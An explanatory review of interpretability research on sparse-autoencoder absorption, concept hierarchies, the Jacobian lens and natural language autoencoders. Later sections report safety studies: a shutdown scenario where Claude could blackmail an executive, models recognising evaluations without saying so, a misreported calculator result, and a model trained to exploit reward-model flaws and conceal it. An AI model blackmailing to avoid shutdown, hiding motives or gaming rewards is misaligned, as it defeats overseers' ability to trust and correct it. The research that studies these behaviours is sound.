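Suppose a layer has a direction $a$ for "animal" and a direction $g$ for "giraffe", both of length one and at right angles. Every giraffe is an animal, so a giraffe gives the activation $a+g$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct it. But the giraffe latent could instead have the dictionary vector $a+g$, with the animal latent inactive for giraffes. The SAE would then reconstruct the activation just as well with only one active latent.

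Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure absorption and proved that an L1 penalty favours it. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The encoder rows $e$ and dictionary vectors $d$ are

$$e_{\text{animal}} = a - \delta g, \quad e_{\text{giraffe}} = g, \quad d_{\text{animal}} = a, \quad d_{\text{giraffe}} = g + \delta a$$

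For a giraffe, the animal latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the giraffe latent has the value 1. The decoder returns $(1-\delta)a + (g+\delta a)$, which is $a+g$ whatever $\delta$ is. Other animals, with the activation $a$, activate only the animal latent and also come back unchanged. If $p_g$ is the share of inputs that show giraffes and $p_o$ the share that show other animals, the average L1 norm is

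$$p_g(2-\delta) + p_o$$

The sparsity penalty falls as $\delta$ rises. With 2% giraffes and 28% other animals, it drops slightly, from 0.32 with no absorption to 0.30 with full absorption, and reconstruction is no worse. The proof lets the giraffe latent's dictionary vector grow longer than one, which many SAEs don't allow. With vectors of length one, full absorption gives the giraffe latent a value of 1.41, still less than the total of 2 for separate latents. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

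The same pressure favoured a single latent for "cat facing left" in the earlier example. Combining concepts that way requires a latent for every combination, but absorption needs no extra latents if the SAE already has one for giraffes. Superclasses are at risk of absorption because each of their classes implies them. If an SAE had a latent for every kind of animal in its training data, each could absorb the "animal" direction, and the animal latent would never need to activate. The network's activations would still contain the superclass information, so a probe trained on superclass labels could find it.

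A general concept's latent can weaken when a specific concept is also present, even if the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, a specific concept appeared with a general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general concept's latent had a value of 1.00 when that concept appeared alone but 0.67 when both appeared. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all of them.

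### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a general concept with a known right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded its activations at the word in question. For each letter, they trained a probe and picked the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. They tested all the SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents in Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection, and the chosen latents were less accurate than the probes in all of them.

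One latent in the fourth layer seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it was not active on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. However, the "short" latent was about five times as active on this word as the first latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

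Switching off the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent's dictionary vector, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the absorbed S direction to spell the word.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A case counts as absorbed only if the letter's own latents don't activate at all and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The rate probably understates the problem, since it leaves out cases where the letter's latents activate weakly or where the effect is spread across several other latents. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and the rate rose with larger dictionaries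 and fewer active latents.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 40 active latents per token. For 49% of the words whose first letter the probe recognised, a more specific latent was active in place of the first-letter latent.

Spelling is an unusual proxy for a superclass, because a language model rarely needs a word's first letter. Bussmann and colleagues give an example closer to "animal", from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had latents of their own. Anyone examining the larger SAE could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

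### Splitting, and the limits of larger dictionaries

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one and divide its inputs between them, whereas in absorption the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for punctuation in a small SAE might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one for capitals and one for lower case. They consider this kind of split fairly harmless because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

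Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and others, which found that when an SAE's dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE's latents, but more sparsely. Cammarata saw a similar trend in neurons when he trained larger image classifiers.

Splitting also has a geometric limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive it in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. A latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a group of such latents that must all be active picks out a convex region, which has no dents or holes. Suppose giraffe activations lie in the middle of those of other animals. A group may still pick out the giraffes, but no group can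 pick out all the animals except giraffes, because any convex region that contains the others also contains the giraffes. Their theorem describes what latents could represent, not what training will find, and TopK latents can have regions that aren't convex.

### How language models arrange general and specific concepts

How much harm absorption does depends partly on how the model itself arranges such concepts. Kiho Park and colleagues studied this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), using the output vectors that Gemma and Llama 3 models have for words. They estimated a vector $\ell$ for each of more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. General and specific concepts tended to satisfy

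$$(\ell_{\text{giraffe}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

The vector for what distinguishes giraffes from animals in general is at right angles to the vector for "animal". The earlier example with four classes has the same geometry. The mean for all its animals is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the mean for cats is (2, 1, 0, 0), so the difference, (0, 1, 0, 0), is at right angles to the mean for animals. Alternatives at the same level form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish, and their vectors need not be at right angles to each other.

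The equation is weaker evidence of a hierarchy than it looks. If the vectors for a group of unrelated words have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average satisfies the equation for every word in the group. A real category vector should also pick out words that weren't used to compute it, and Park and colleagues' vectors generally did.

If this geometry is right, the model's vector for "giraffe" already includes the vector for "animal". An absorbing latent with the dictionary vector $a+g$ then represents giraffes correctly, and the only error is that the animal latent fails to activate on them.

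### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, make this silence costly. In Bussmann and colleagues' largest version, the first 2,048 latents had to rebuild each activation on their own, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. If $\mathcal{M}$ is this list of sizes, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert z - W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)} f^{(m)} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2$$

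where $(m)$ means that only the first $m$ latents take part. Suppose "animal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "giraffe" comes later. When the smallest dictionary rebuilds $a+g$, the squared error is 1 if the animal latent is active and 2 if it is silent, because the giraffe latent isn't there to help. Absorption therefore raises the error in every reconstruction that includes "animal" but not "giraffe".

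With 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. They used one latent on average to represent a first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. They also isolated concepts better, so deleting one concept's latents did less damage to others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%), and they took about 50% longer to train.

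The nested loss favors concepts that reduce error across many inputs, and these are common but not necessarily abstract. A rare abstract concept, such as deception, may be left out of the smallest dictionary. If a general concept and a specific one first appear at the same dictionary size, they take part in all the same reconstructions, so nothing prevents one from absorbing the other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every training run.

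### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents in one pass. Theirs uses matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that chooses latents one after another. It starts with the whole activation as the residual $r$, finds the dictionary vector $d_j$ that best matches it, and subtracts that vector's contribution:

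$$j = \arg\max_i\, d_i \cdot r, \qquad f_j \leftarrow f_j + d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$$

It then repeats these steps with the new residual. For the activation $2a+g$, the dot products are 2 for "animal" and 1 for "giraffe", so the encoder chooses "animal" first. The residual is then $g$, so the encoder chooses "giraffe" second. Each new residual is at right angles to the vector just chosen, which suits the geometry that Park and colleagues describe.

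Costa and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific versions each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed general concepts into specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but made related specific concepts look like opposites. Only the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) recovered both the relations between levels and those among specific concepts, although it too failed when the specific concepts were very similar.

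On activations from four image networks, the MP-SAE also explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Letting it choose more latents after training never increases the reconstruction error. However, its dictionary vectors overlap more overall, and Costa and colleagues warn that a step-by-step search may not find the best combination. They present the method as a way to study hierarchical concepts and don't claim it is a better SAE in general.

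The procedure doesn't rule out absorption either. If the dictionary contains a single vector in the direction of $2a+g$, its dot product with the activation is about 2.24, so the encoder selects it before "animal" and leaves none of the activation unexplained. Only experiments can show whether this happens in a real network.

### What should a discovered hierarchy look like?

Each of these designs came with its own tests. To compare them on the same terms, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general "parent" latents and more specific "children". The table uses the paper's example, in which "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

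| Requirement | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent has a recognisable meaning | MonoSemanticity score |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" | Share of pairs in which the child has the higher MonoSemanticity score |
| Sibling similarity | Rackets and serves are related | Average similarity between the children's top images |
| Activation implication | If "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" | How often the parent is active when the child is |
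| Activation dominance | Evidence for "tennis" is at least as strong as for "tennis serve" | How often the parent's value is at least the child's when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | A tennis photograph usually activates a child too | How often some child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" gets stronger as its strongest child does | Rank correlation over images with an active child |

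The team trained six types of SAE on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image patches that Gemma 4 E2B processes. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, and the team trained every type three times. Apart from an ordinary TopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka design and the MP-SAE, they included three other designs:

- A second kind of Matryoshka SAE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, nests the sparsity levels instead of the dictionaries. It must rebuild each activation from its 64 largest latent values, then from its 128 largest, and so on up to all of them.
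- EWG-SAE divides the dictionary into separate groups and penalises each group differently.
- H-SAE builds the hierarchy in, with 361 parents that have 16 children each.

Most of these SAEs don't have explicit parent-child links between latents, so Grandien and colleagues had to infer them. For CLIP and DINOv2, they recorded the latents' values on 500,000 images. They made one latent the parent of another if at least 90% of the second latent's total activation occurred when the first was also active. They then removed small isolated groups and parents with very many children, and computed the scores on another 500,000 images. The 90% rule almost guarantees a high score for activation implication, so the other scores are more informative.

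The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over the three training runs. The top level counts as the first.

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or below | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, but parents' and children's strengths don't match, and parents often appear without children |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK, and often slightly worse |
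| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | More consistent activity, but abstractness close to chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | More frequent and consistent activity, and the only deep hierarchy |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent activity by design, but most children have no clear meaning |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | No hierarchy found |

The trends were similar for the other two networks, which suggests that the problems come mainly from how people train SAEs. Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as its child strengthens. Every type of SAE with a hierarchy had many groups with this negative correlation, although the average correlation was positive.

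The MP-SAE result is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' success on artificial concepts, but the two studies tested different things. Costa and colleagues compared dictionary vectors with known concepts, while Grandien and colleagues looked at which latents were active together. After MP-SAE's encoder activates a latent, it subtracts that latent's contribution from what remains to be reconstructed, so it is unlikely to also activate a similar one. When Grandien and colleagues linked MP-SAE latents by another measure of similarity, they got a hierarchy, but the child was more specific than its parent in only about 3% of pairs.

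The nested-sparsity SAE has the deepest hierarchy, but its depth adds detail at best. Its latents became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly any more specific below that. About 1,700 latents were active on largely the same images as another child of the same parent, so many may be near-duplicates.

Some of its groups are sensible. A "birds" latent has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels are also grouped under birds, probably because of their wings. Another parent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which are linked by the word "pool", an association CLIP presumably picked up from captions. Someone who saw only the size of the hierarchy might mistake this group for an abstract concept.

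The abstractness score can mislead too, because it rates a latent as general when its images look unalike, which also happens when the latent has no clear meaning. The score ordered 94% of parent–child pairs correctly in ImageNet's own hierarchy, but those categories all have clear meanings. Grandien and colleagues recommend using the scores alongside human inspection.

### Do latents follow ImageNet's taxonomy?

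The 1,000 ImageNet classes belong to the WordNet hierarchy, so learned concepts can be compared directly with superclasses. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For each latent, they listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet group containing them all. They then computed the latent's coverage, the share of that group's classes that activate it. One latent in layer 24 responded to seven of the 59 bird classes, a coverage of 0.119.

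Most latents in layer 24 responded to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. Ninety latents in layer 36 responded to several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1, including latents for sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, so it was not just reproducing a taxonomy from its training.

But these 90 are fewer than 1% of the 12,288 latents in that SAE, and none of the groups that Olson and colleagues name is nearly as broad as "animal". A latent can reach full coverage more easily when its group is small, and the whale latent's examples are just orcas and grey whales. Absorption may partly explain the shortage of broad latents, since a "bird" latent that missed a few species would have a coverage below 1, but Olson and colleagues didn't test this.

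### Abstract concepts outside a taxonomy

The best-known examples of abstract latents come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They also saw splitting, with one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponding to 11 in the largest. But many latents were abstract in ways that have nothing to do with a taxonomy.

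One latent was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and also for photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The concept is very specific, but the latent is abstract in that it does not depend on a particular language or medium. Another latent responded to errors in computer code, such as dividing by zero, in several programming languages, but not to typing errors in ordinary English.

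The team tested such labels by steering. When they raised the code-error latent on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. This is good evidence that the latent represents something like "this code is wrong", because a latent for one particular kind of mistake would be unlikely to have both effects.

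Other latents seemed to track secrecy and sycophantic praise. Raising the secrecy latent made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to hide something from the user. Raising the sycophantic praise latent made it effusively praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these latents. A model trained on novels and news reports needs to recognise lies, and a latent for recognising them may not be active when the model itself lies. Steering showed what latents can do, but it often pushed them well beyond their normal range, so it didn't show what they usually do. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

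Later work at Anthropic supports the finding about languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same latents were active each time. Replacing the latents for "antonym" with those for "synonym" changed the answer in all three languages.

Latents that respond to both pictures and text seem to be less common, at least in the models other teams have studied. They were a small minority of the latents Lanza and colleagues examined. Costa and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on CLIP's activations for photographs and their captions, and most latents responded to only one or the other. Their MP-SAE had many more latents that responded to both, so the type of SAE can partly determine whether a concept looks abstract.

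Absorption raises more doubt about the latents for deception. Chanin and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests measured precision (how often a latent's concept is present when the latent is active) but not recall (how often the latent is active when its concept is present). The "starts with S" latent would also have looked convincing to anyone who examined only the words that activated it. A deception latent could activate reliably on lies in fiction but stay inactive on falsified accounts if a latent for accounting fraud had absorbed them.

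## What do language models represent beyond the words they are about to produce?

A language model's vocabulary gives it a ready-made dictionary, whereas an SAE has to learn one from data. Before each new token, the model assigns a logit to every token in the vocabulary, much as an image classifier assigns one to every class. Reading a language model's activations through its vocabulary therefore resembles a class-anchored analysis, with tokens as the classes. The vocabulary covers far more than ImageNet's classes do, including words such as "fraud", "past" and "animal", but it is still a fixed list of the model's possible outputs, so a concept can be missing from it.

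### Reading an activation as words

A language model holds one activation for each token of the text so far, and each layer updates it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works well in late layers. Earlier layers can represent the same word along a different direction, and the highest-scoring tokens there are often meaningless fragments.

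The tuned lens corrects for the change of direction by fitting a linear map and an offset at each layer to predict the model's final output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that this training tends to hide intermediate steps. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, with layer numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In their own lens, the top word changed across successive layers from "color" to "Mars" to "red". A lens trained to predict the output does best by producing the answer as early as possible, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

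### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a change in an activation affects what the model outputs, either immediately or later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that describes this effect, with one entry for each pair of an earlier neuron and a final one. The J-lens averages these matrices over all such pairs of positions, in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

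$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then treats the result as a final activation:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which rank the whole vocabulary. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

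The averaging is important because it can cancel effects that depend on the passage. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the token "web" has the row (1, 0) in $W_U$, and "spider" has the row (0, 1). For the activation (3, 0), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. Suppose also that raising the first neuron by 1 changes the final activation by (0.6, 0.9) in one passage and by (−0.6, 0.1) in another. The average change is (0, 0.5), because the effects on "web" cancel out and the tendency towards "spider" remains. Without the rescaling, the J-lens therefore gives "web" a score of 0 and "spider" a score of 1.5 for the same activation.

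Each token's row of $W_U J_\ell$ is its J-lens vector, which serves as a concept vector for that token. The J-lens starts from the outputs and uses the average slopes to find these vectors, so nobody has to collect examples. TCAV also uses slopes, but to measure how a concept vector it already has affects a class.

The team compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

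### How much of an activation is in the J-space?

A vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has neurons, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation, even one that has nothing to do with words.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more J-lens vectors typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding random directions did. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. It carried almost no meaningful content in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly represented the next token.

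The J-space part of a concept vector can have a large effect even though it holds little of the vector's variance. The team built concept vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", using a difference of means, and found that a median of only 6–7% of each vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they swapped part of the vector for its choice with the same part of the vector for another item in the category. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remaining parts, rescaled to the same size.

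This result is less surprising than it looks, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. Concepts the model uses without naming them are a better test of whether it represents more than the words it is about to produce.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens ranked "spider" near the top in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else the same, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

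Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. This is evidence against the objection that the swaps might work only because the "spider" vector contains some of the answer "8".

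The team also built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. Only about 10–15% of a probe's variance lay in the J-space, yet swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%, or in 6% when the team also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is the strongest evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning, because the probes did not depend on the J-lens.

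The model can also use the same vector to answer several questions. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 42 of 48 swaps between countries but in none of 48 between number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space but in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for those words.

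Some of the words in the readouts are assessments of a situation. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. While the model processed the emails, the readouts included "fake" and "fictional". "Fake" is abstract in the same way as deception, since no single feature of an email makes it fake. Removing the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words reduced the share of responses in which the model wrote that the situation was a test from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from none in 180 to 13. So the vectors represent something that affects both what the model writes about the test and what it does.

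### What a reading through the vocabulary misses

If the J-space holds at most a tenth of the variance, most of what a language model represents is outside the J-space. Several of the team's experiments show what kind of information this includes.

In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage with regular line breaks. It broke lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens readout. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model therefore uses line length in both tasks, but a researcher who read only the J-lens during ordinary writing would conclude that it had no concept of line length.

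The result for tense was similar. After the team removed the J-space part of a probe for tense, a past-tense sentence still moved the probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Tense was present in the activations but missing from a reading based on output labels, like pose in the earlier example of cats and trucks.

A third experiment used passages in languages such as Spanish. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of a question about the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The team concludes that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the J-space. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the swap left the passage's own tokens untouched and the model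 could still use those. The line-length experiment doesn't have this problem, because its swap covered every position.

To test which tasks need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Even the heaviest version of this removal barely affected sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a given text. Accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero. Scores on translation, summaries, sonnets and open trivia questions fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because the written steps partly replace the J-space.

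The team describes this as a split between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but it could also be a split between choosing an answer and producing one. Most of the tasks that survived have a fixed set of answers or an answer already in the prompt, whereas trivia questions need little reasoning but require the model to produce a name.

The J-lens can show the result of a step in a calculation without showing how the model computed it. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts contained 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. But swapping out the vector for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

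The team also used an SAE to sort the remaining activity. Excluding latents that only promote the next token, at most about 15% of the latents lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Many of the others tracked details of syntax and layout, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. This is some evidence that the J-lens favours more abstract concepts, although SAEs also miss some information and can mix both kinds in one latent.

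The J-lens misses some concepts because its word list has only one vector per token, so "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". To handle longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, it averages the activations just before the word would appear and finds the direction that best separates that word from the rest. The template lens recovered longer intermediate words about as often as short ones, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer words. But someone still has to choose the words beforehand. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" in one readout could belong to many different thoughts.

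### Turning activations into sentences

A different approach lets a language model describe the activation in its own words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two such models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and has to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both to minimise the reconstruction error:

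$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

An NLA is like an SAE with text in place of the sparse code. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes texts like those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

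This loss doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of ordinary text. To produce these summaries, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read a passage and imagine what a language model would need to keep track of at the point where the passage ends. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

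This first stage alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A plausible summary of the preceding text is therefore enough to get roughly half of the final score. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the $R^2$ only slightly, which is good evidence that the explanations don't rely on a private code.

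An $R^2$ of 0.6–0.8 is much higher than the J-space's share of the variance, which is at most 10%. The figures come from different measures and mostly different models, but the two methods also put different things into words. The J-lens finds words that the model is disposed to say, while an NLA can describe anything that helps to rebuild the activation, including an unfinished list or a formal style. Much of the activity outside the J-space may therefore be describable even though it doesn't push the model towards any particular word.

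### What the explanations got right

In one case study, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. For one message that received a reply in Russian, the explanations described the writer as a Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne." The team suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

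In another case, the model had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate analysis based on SAE latents supported this.

The reconstructor also makes steering possible. For a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the poem ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have promoted that word.

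A second steering test rules this out. The model was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions also offered a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no numbers to copy. The explanation had apparently captured something about the reward. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

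NLA explanations also suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests more often than it says so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs in 16% of responses to a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried.

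These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled, and they include explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model that recognises a benchmark's format doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested. The J-lens offers a partial check. Gurnee and colleagues scored positions by how highly the J-lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation". A position flagged by the NLA scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

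### False statements and borrowed knowledge

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation for the carrot couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the explanations against the original texts. General statements about a text's theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a single statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction improved.

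Such checks work only for statements about the text, not for claims that the model "suspects" something. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a likely suspicion from the rest of the activation.

This problem also affects the most impressive practical result, in which researchers asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictitious study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit many of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The agents had to find the common cause of these habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, and agents without one succeeded in fewer than 3%, even when they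 had other interpretability tools. The SAE's latents covered individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model flaws.

The NLA's own training data didn't include the fictitious study, but both of its models started as copies of the model under investigation, which had learned about the study. The verbalizer might therefore have supplied this knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. However, NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so the explanations depend on what the chosen layer contains. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation represents.

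### How the two methods compare with SAEs

| | Sparse autoencoder | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for one activation | Values for a small number of latents | A ranking of single tokens | A few short paragraphs |
| What it can't express | Concepts without a latent | Concepts without a one-token name, and relations between concepts | Information that the verbalizer can't put into words |
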